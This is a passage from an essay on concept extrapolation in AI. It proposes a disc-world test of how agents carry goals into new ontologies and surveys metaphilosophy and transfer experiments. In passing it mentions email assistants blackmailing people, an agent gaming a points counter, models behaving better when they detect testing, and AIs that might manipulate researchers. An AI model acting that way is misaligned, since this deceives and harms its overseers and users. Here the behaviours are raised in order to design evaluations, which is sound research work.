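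For listing, the agent submits four rules for counting discs, and its score is the proportion of the designer's four readings that these rules match. Suppose the simulator records 20 quantities that, in the old world, always equalled the number of discs. An agent that picked four of them at random would match 20% of the readings on average.

The designer also needs enough runs. Let *p*₀ be the chance level and *p*₁ the success rate that the test should be able to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of runs must be about

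*n* = [1.96√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)².

For an agent that chooses correctly 35% of the time, where chance is 25%, this gives 157 runs. Comparing two agents takes more runs because both scores are uncertain. Distinguishing 60% accuracy from 50% takes about 390 separate runs per agent. If both agents face the same runs and exactly one is right in 30% of them, about 235 shared runs are enough.

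By this standard, existing tests are small. With 92 pairs, *TASTE* leaves each model's score uncertain by about ten points either way, so a test of that size would miss a true gain from 50% to 60% about half the time. Asking many questions about one world provides less information than asking each about a different world, because an agent that misunderstands the world will get many of them wrong together. If each world has ten questions and answers about the same world have a correlation of 0.2, matching the precision of 390 independent runs takes about 1,090 questions spread over 109 worlds.

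An agent might also fail because it never worked out how the pigment behaves. The designer can check this by asking the agent to predict the outcome of each plan, and then score only the worlds it understood. Leading models should be able to learn how the pigment behaves. R&D World reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using software that preserves its reasoning between moves, scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. No leading model had reached 1% when the games came out. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, once a leading model understands a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

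The design would test a much larger change than CoinRun did. It would still depend on the designer's list of readings, and discs have no feelings, so success with discs would be weak evidence about pain.

### Models that already know the answer

A language model can pass a historical test by remembering what happened. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a model five episodes, each with two rival accounts, and asked which account reinterpreted the old theory. The model was right 87% of the time when it saw the names and 48% when the researchers had replaced them, close to the 50% expected by chance. Accuracy on the relativity episode stayed at 100% because the formula is recognisable even with different symbols.

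Memory may not explain the whole drop. Accuracy also fell, from 83% to 25%, on the two of the five episodes that the researchers had constructed themselves, for which there was presumably no history to remember. Names identify quantities, so removing them makes a question harder even for someone who is reasoning out the answer instead of remembering it.

*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a modern model to forget later knowledge doesn't reliably work. A better method is to train a model only on old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters that predicts events less well the further they fall after 1913. Researchers could ask it whether the Declaration of Independence implies that women throughout America should have the vote, which was still disputed in 1913. Its cutoff is too late to test the change to special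 relativity, which Einstein published in 1905. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) mentions a family of models called Ranke-4B with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, so researchers could also compare models with cutoffs before and after a change. All of these models are far smaller than today's leading ones, and a failure might only reflect their size.

Researchers can also check whether a model recognises its test material. *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* first asked models whether they recognised a paper, but suspects that the few that said yes had imagined it. A second check had them guess the authors' surnames from the title. Invented worlds avoid most but not all of this problem. Philosophers have argued over whether a ship stays the same ship when someone replaces its planks, and a model that has read their arguments could list "untouched originals" and "gate-openers" without thinking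 much about discs.

Training on the test is a separate problem. The developer of the GPT-1900 model trained it on physics contradictions and published the version from training that scored highest on the test, which tends to inflate the result. In the disc world, an agent trained on thousands of pigment grids might memorize the four readings. Testing it on new grids wouldn't reveal this, so the designer should keep whole kinds of change out of training, such as a world where the discs turn out to be waves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) helpfully identifies which of its alignment tests the company built after training.

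### Saying what people want and doing it

A written exam on extending values would have missed the email assistants' blackmail, because they could give good ethical advice. In the disc world, the designer can measure the gap between advice and action by asking the agent which plan is wanted in some runs and letting it act in others. The designer can also leave the old points counter on the screen, now counting separate patches. Suppose the agent names the right plan in 80% of the runs where it is asked, but carries it out in only 55% of the runs where it acts, and cuts the discs in half in most of the rest. It has listed and chosen well, and its remaining problem lies in what drives its behaviour.

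A model that behaves well in a test may not do so in real use, particularly if it can tell that it is being tested. OpenAI warns that seeing no failures doesn't show that a model is reliable in every setting. An agent that made no mistakes in 390 independent runs could still have a true failure rate of nearly 0.8%, or about 7,700 mistakes in a million decisions. That estimate assumes the agent acts the same way when nobody is testing it.

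## Whether the lessons carry over to other philosophical problems

An agent that passed the disc test would show that it can carry one kind of goal into one kind of unfamiliar world. The skill would be much more useful if it also helped with questions like whether insects matter morally. Wei Dai hoped for something like this in 2012, at the end of the essay about the coin-collecting robot. Dai had thought of selfishness and pain as separate problems, but came to see both as ontological crises. If many ethical problems are of this type, a generic algorithm for moving between any two ontologies might solve them all.

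### Philosophy as the extension of concepts

The best argument for Dai's hope is that philosophers already spend much of their time extending concepts. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, by Carlsmith, gives the example of knowledge. A philosopher proposes that knowledge is true belief held for good reason. But suppose someone reads the time off a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Their belief is true and well supported, yet most people wouldn't call it knowledge, so the philosopher has to change the definition or overrule the intuition. Carlsmith compares our ordinary judgements to training data, and the strange cases to inputs outside it. On this view, an AI that learned to extend *diamond* well would have practised much of what it needs to extend *knowledge* or *person*.

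The usual aim of this back-and-forth is reflective equilibrium, where someone's general principles and particular judgements fit together. A reader of the essay warned against building that aim into an AI because some philosophers reject the method.

Carlsmith divides the problem into capability and disposition. An AI needs to be able to do philosophy in ways that people would endorse on reflection, and it needs to actually do so. Carlsmith expects the capability to come eventually, since a superintelligent AI would know very well how people would extend a concept, and thinks disposition is the main difficulty. This is the accountant's problem applied to a whole method of reasoning instead of a single answer. Transfer could therefore be partial, with an AI's understanding carrying over to a new subject while its motivation does not.

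Carlsmith's main example is manipulation. People learned to tell persuasion from manipulation through dealings between parents and children, or advertisers and customers. For an AI that can predict how each sentence will affect a listener, almost every conversation falls outside that experience. The AI often can't ask for guidance, because the situation may be too complicated to explain or there may be no time. Sometimes it can foresee that one wording of its question will get a yes and another a no, so it needs a view of what counts as manipulation before it can ask.

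Few concepts need to be clarified so urgently. We can see without subtle philosophy that an AI shouldn't kill everyone or lie about its motives. Someone who values life can also leave open whether a very strange case, such as a self-replicating pattern in a computer, is alive, because the features that make it strange may also make it matter less. Carlsmith would therefore first build AIs that don't go rogue, and then use them to work on the finer questions. Armstrong, who thinks alignment can't be split into simpler problems, would presumably doubt that this is possible. The concept of manipulation is harder to leave for later, because the AIs helping with the research could manipulate the researchers.

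### Philosophy as the search for new ontologies

Ruthenis's *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* connects philosophy with changes of ontology even more closely. It describes philosophical reasoning as the search for a small set of concepts that lets people make accurate predictions throughout a domain and study its parts separately. Phlogiston failed as such a concept because chemists had to give it positive mass in some materials and negative mass in metals.

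Ruthenis builds the formal version on Wentworth's natural abstractions. If *L*₁, …, *Lₙ* are detailed descriptions of parts of the world, the aim is to find a summary *H* such that

*P*(*L*₁, …, *Lₙ* | *H*) ≈ *P*(*L*₁ | *H*) × … × *P*(*Lₙ* | *H*).

This is the mediation condition from the theorem about Alice and Bob, with more than two observations. If each *Lᵢ* describes a different tree, *H* is what trees have in common, and once you know it, counting the leaves on one tree gives you no information about the next. Ruthenis distinguishes finding *H* from using an *H* that people already have, and counts only the first as philosophical reasoning. Working out how a fault in a nuclear reactor would affect energy policy may be very hard, but it needs only existing concepts. A search for new concepts could produce a new physics or a new theory of mind.

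This is a good argument that the ability to find concepts is general. But an agent in an ontological crisis has a different problem. De Blanc's thermostat already had its new concepts, and the problem was how to translate its old goal into them. An AI that became very good at Ruthenis' kind of philosophy might have ontological crises more often.

Ruthenis argues that the same method works for ethics, with moral feelings as the data. For example, a person who feels bad about stealing can imagine a theft that nobody would ever discover, to learn whether the feeling comes from a sense of fairness or a fear of punishment. The next step is to generalise from "I don't like to steal" and "I don't like to kill" to "I don't want to hurt people", and eventually from one person's values to a society's. Ruthenis admits that an "ought" enters this process when someone chooses the data, such as by leaving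 out violent criminals. This seems to be a large concession, because a researcher working out American values in 1875 would have had to decide how much weight to give women's opinions, which is close to what the suffragists were arguing about.

### The case for metaphilosophy

By 2019, Dai was interested in a broader project than an algorithm for ontologies: metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how to answer philosophical questions well. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* argues that philosophy is very slow but may be able to tackle any kind of problem, so people should use it to find faster methods. Philosophers worked out how to do science and logic, for example, and others then used those methods to answer individual questions much more quickly. Dai would like philosophers to find faster methods for philosophy itself.

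The essay also gives reasons to doubt that a machine could learn philosophy just by imitating people. It divides philosophical reasoning into proposing ideas, evaluating them, and changing how one does both in response to past arguments. A machine might learn to evaluate arguments from human ratings, but it would have few examples of original ideas to learn from, and nobody can observe how a philosopher's habits of thought change. The dataset of rated arguments tests evaluation, and the disc test would test listing and choosing interpretations, but neither measures whether a system reasons better after a long argument than it did before. Nobody can tell when philosophers have finished, either. Dai compares them to a computer that will eventually stop at the right answer but may revise its output any number of times first, so nobody can tell whether its current answer is final.

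In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai describes coming to the subject through probability and decision theory and finding almost nobody else there. One reader replied that the subject is so broad that it contains everything. The reader thought people reason badly in long abstract chains, and expected to learn more philosophy from building a company. The reader also suggested that there may be no correct way to do philosophy, any more than there are correct preferences. Dai asked which philosophical questions a company would help answer, but accepted that there might be no correct method and wished more people would study that possibility. If the reader is right, there may be no generic algorithm to find.

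### When there are two of you

Dai's puzzles about probability show how far concept extension can get. Suppose you know that someone will toss a fair coin while you are asleep. If it lands heads, nothing will happen. If it lands tails, a machine will make an exact copy of you, and the two of you will wake up in identical rooms. When you wake up, how likely is it that the coin landed heads?

One answer is a half, because the coin is fair and you always knew that you would wake up. The other is a third. In 1,000 tosses, about 500 people wake up after heads and 1,000 after tails, so a third of those who wake up do so after heads. (In a better-known version, called Sleeping Beauty, there is only one sleeper, who wakes once after heads and twice after tails but forgets the first waking.)

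So far, this resembles the case of mass. The old concept of probability combined several things that used to agree, including how often something happens, what the evidence supports and which bets are fair. With copies, they may not. Suppose everyone who wakes up can buy a ticket that pays £1 if the coin landed heads. If you care about the total that you and any copy win, the fair price *p* satisfies

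½(1 − *p*) = ½ × 2*p*,

so *p* is a third. If you care about the average winnings per person, the right-hand side is ½*p* and the fair price is a half. Which bet is fair therefore depends on how you value your copies, and no ordinary bet has ever required anyone to decide that.

A choice between rules for probability, unlike the choice between the two kinds of mass, can change what someone believes about the world. Suppose two theories of the universe fit every observation equally well, but one implies a trillion times as many people in your situation as the other. The kind of counting that gave a third makes that theory a trillion times as likely, without any test of it.

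A common way to avoid this is to reason as if you were chosen at random from everyone who will ever live. But suppose there will be either 200 billion people in total or 200 trillion, and both seem equally likely at first. If you are roughly the 100 billionth person, the smaller total becomes 1,000 times as likely as the larger one, so you should be 99.9% sure that humanity will end fairly soon. This is a version of the doomsday argument. People can avoid either conclusion by adjusting the rules, but this tends to produce strange results in other cases.

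In an infinite universe, the old concept may give no answer. Suppose that infinitely many copies of you wake up after heads and infinitely many after tails. If you list them in the repeating order heads, tails, half the people on the list woke up after heads. If you list the same people in the repeating order heads, tails, tails, a third did. Both lists contain everyone exactly once, so the result of dividing the favourable cases by all the cases depends on the order of the list.

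Some of the skills used in concept extrapolation help here. Philosophers have noticed that the concept of probability breaks down, listed its possible meanings, and tested each on odd cases. But with the captioned faces, a person could settle the meaning by labelling one picture, because they knew what the labels were for. Past users of the word "probability" had no purpose that would select one of the two infinite lists. Ruthenis expects a satisfactory theory of such cases to advance both probability and decision theory, but notes that it would have no immediate practical use. People who adopted the wrong theory might therefore not find out for a long time.

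### Different checks for physics and ethics

Ethics also lacks the experimental feedback that physics has, as Carlsmith noted. In other subjects where claims are hard to check, people can often test their methods on easier cases. Someone who doubts a long-range forecasting method can test it on short-range forecasts, and someone who doubts an argument that a powerful AI is safe can look at how similar arguments turned out for less dangerous systems. We can't test moral reasoning this way, because we can't settle even the easier moral questions by observation.

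The right extension may also be particular to humans. Carlsmith considers whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no single correct way to extend our moral practices to this question, but we might still want an AI to extend them in our way because it is ours, even though we can't describe it well. Intelligent aliens would probably develop methods like ours for judging whether a new machine is safe, because bad methods would eventually lead to accidents, but nothing similar would force them to think about pigs as we do. Teaching ethics to an AI might therefore be more like bringing someone up in a culture than like teaching them chemistry. A method that successfully extended the concept of temperature to quantum mechanics might work badly for fairness.

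In a reply to Carlsmith's essay, Dai objected that much of human philosophy must be wrong, given how much people disagree. Developers would have to either impose their own tradition on everyone else or have their AIs somehow reproduce the whole range of traditions, and Dai finds neither acceptable. Carlsmith had treated this as a version of the question of whom an AI should be aligned with. But it also affects whether the lessons transfer, because a method that succeeds by copying how one group of people extends concepts will carry that group's mistakes into every subject where anyone applies it.

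### Problems that nobody has noticed

A reader of *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* suggested building successively better models of philosophical reasoning and testing them against each other and against held-out human reasoning. If the models kept agreeing as they improved, people could follow plans that most of the models rated acceptable. Dai replied that the models might fail on entire classes of philosophical problems that nobody yet knows exist, so nobody would notice the failure.

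In a 2026 interview with Forethought, an organisation that studies how the world should prepare for advanced AI, Dai discussed "illegible problems", crucial issues that hardly anyone is aware of. Ontological crises are no longer in that category, since they now have standard examples, a formal theory and some benchmarks. If a company solves them and its system passes every test of concept extension, the company may feel confident enough to release it, even though the system reasons no better than before about copies or about something nobody has thought of yet. Dai therefore suggests that philosophers explain the hard problems to AI researchers, decision-makers and the public, and not necessarily attack them directly.

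No list of solved problems could refute this argument, so it is hard to know how much weight to give it. It has some historical support. Mathematicians had worked on probability for about three centuries before anyone proposed the doomsday argument, even though proposing it required no new experiment.

### Might philosophical competence come by default?

If AI systems become good philosophers just by becoming more intelligent, it matters less whether concept extrapolation helps them with other philosophical problems. Ruthenis expects this to happen because dividing the world into parts that an agent can study separately saves computation. Any efficient agent with limited resources would therefore learn to do it, in philosophy as elsewhere.

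Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), a personal guest post for Forethought, is more cautious. The author puts the chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions at about 60%, and thinks AIs will likely at least come closer than people do. One argument draws an analogy with evolution. Natural selection gave our ancestors a general ability to reason, which led to philosophical knowledge even though understanding puzzles in decision theory didn't help them have more children. One of the author's examples of such knowledge is that the answer in Sleeping Beauty is a third, which won't persuade people who are convinced it's a half. The author concedes that careful reasoning might only make an AI's beliefs consistent, without correcting its mistaken starting points.

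The post also describes a plan by Carl Shulman that depends on transfer. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs to follow different rules of reasoning, such as how much to trust intuitions and how much to value simplicity. They would see which rules worked best in subjects where people can check the answers, such as mathematics and forecasting, and then ask the AIs that used those rules philosophical questions. The plan has much the same weakness as training an agent on levels where the coin is always on the right. An AI that trusts moral intuitions and one that ignores them could be equally good at predicting the weather, so their forecasts wouldn't show which of them to believe about pigs. The post suggests combining several AIs and looking for agreement, but agreement can mislead too, as it did when the models of materials were applied to unfamiliar structures.

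Dai has warned for years that AI might be "differentially bad at philosophy". Developers need either huge amounts of data or fast, easily obtained feedback to train a system, and philosophy provides neither. *Can AI make advancements in moral philosophy by writing* similarly argues that if philosophy consists of the questions left over after people move those they know how to study into separate fields, then nobody knows how to train an AI to do it well. Dai's main concern is that AIs might surpass people in most subjects while still lagging in philosophy, and that by then it could be too late to stop. AIs that recognised this weakness and its implications might support a pause, but Dai expects them to lack that kind of judgement as well.

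These views conflict less than they seem to, because Dai could be right about the next few years even if the others are right about the long run. Bentham's Bulldog is discussing what is possible in principle and doesn't predict when it will happen, and Carlsmith accepts that getting the capability early might take deliberate work.

Recent models have made some people more hopeful. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, the AI safety researcher davidad was surprised in 2025 when successive leading models began to answer his questions about wisdom well. In January 2026 he debated Gabriel Alfour, who sharply disagreed with him, about whether *good* is a natural abstraction. Good answers to davidad's questions are evidence that a model can reason wisely, but weaker evidence that it is disposed to act wisely. Ruthenis imagines an AI that is built to follow the surface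 meaning of its orders and is told to earn as much money as possible by any means. It would think wisely about how to earn the money, but it wouldn't ask whether a wiser person would have given the order.

### Evidence from training

Researchers could test transfer most directly by training two copies of a model for the same length of time, one on many invented worlds like the disc simulator and the other on difficult puzzles that don't require it to extend any concepts. The second copy is needed for comparison because almost any extra training might help a little. They would then give both models philosophical tasks of another kind, such as finding the flaw in an argument about free will or working out what a rule for counting copies implies in an infinite universe. If the first model did better on these tasks, that would support Dai's hope from 2012. If it did better only on questions like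 whether a carbon-14 crystal is diamond, concept extension would look like a narrower skill. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

The closest results come from studies of other kinds of training. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) took a small language model already trained on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals, and trained one copy on programming tasks and another on general requests, such as summarising and brainstorming. An AI judge scored the models on 67 English scenarios that involved moral uncertainty, including how to treat new kinds of beings. The original model scored 58.0%, the copy trained on programming scored 71.9%, and the copy trained on general requests scored 46.4%.

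So training on programming, which has no obvious connection to ethics, was followed by a much better score in moral reasoning. But when the researchers included scenarios in Malay and Hindi, the two trained copies scored almost the same, 51.2% for programming and 52.3% for general requests. Seawell and colleagues attribute this mainly to Hindi, because the copy trained on programming replied in Hindi more often and wrote it badly. The original difference might also partly reflect style, since a longer and better organised answer gives a judge more to approve of. The experiment shows that training in one subject can change how a model handles another, but not that the model acquired a general skill in philosophy.

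Transfer between subjects is also uneven. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that performance in mathematics, programming and science often improved when a model trained on other subjects. Performance improved much less in logic, simulation and questions about tables, which the paper notes are less common in initial training. Initial training includes a great deal of philosophy, so by this reasoning training in other subjects might improve performance in philosophy too. It would be least likely to help with a kind of problem that nobody has written about.

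Results from the dataset of rated arguments favour both sides. Cooper and colleagues measured how often models ranked two objections to the same argument in the wrong order, giving more weight to the pairs that people had rated furthest apart. Random answers had an error of 0.173 and the old GPT-3.5 had 0.158, while GPT-5 had only 0.080. Models that were better in general were usually better at this too, as believers in competence by default would expect. (Models might get some of these right by recognising the style of the writing, because the long objections that the researchers wrote themselves were almost always strong.)

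Cooper and colleagues also compared ten pairs of models that differed in whether they reasoned at length before answering. Extended reasoning reduced the error in six pairs, increased it in three and made no difference in one, with an average improvement of only about 0.001. Their best guess is that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, and that the training doesn't generalise to philosophy. Dai would predict this pattern. However, the models were from 2025, and repeating the comparison with current ones could give a different result. If extended reasoning now helped as much with philosophical arguments as with mathematics, there would be less reason for Dai's worry about a lag.

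Evidence about problems that nobody has noticed is harder to find, but history could provide some. Researchers could take a model trained only on text from before 1913, describe the machine that copies sleepers, and ask what could go wrong with the usual rules of probability. A harder test would leave out the machine and ask only where those rules might fail. If the model still came up with copies or infinite universes, that would be good evidence that an AI can discover a whole class of problems that the people it learned from had missed.
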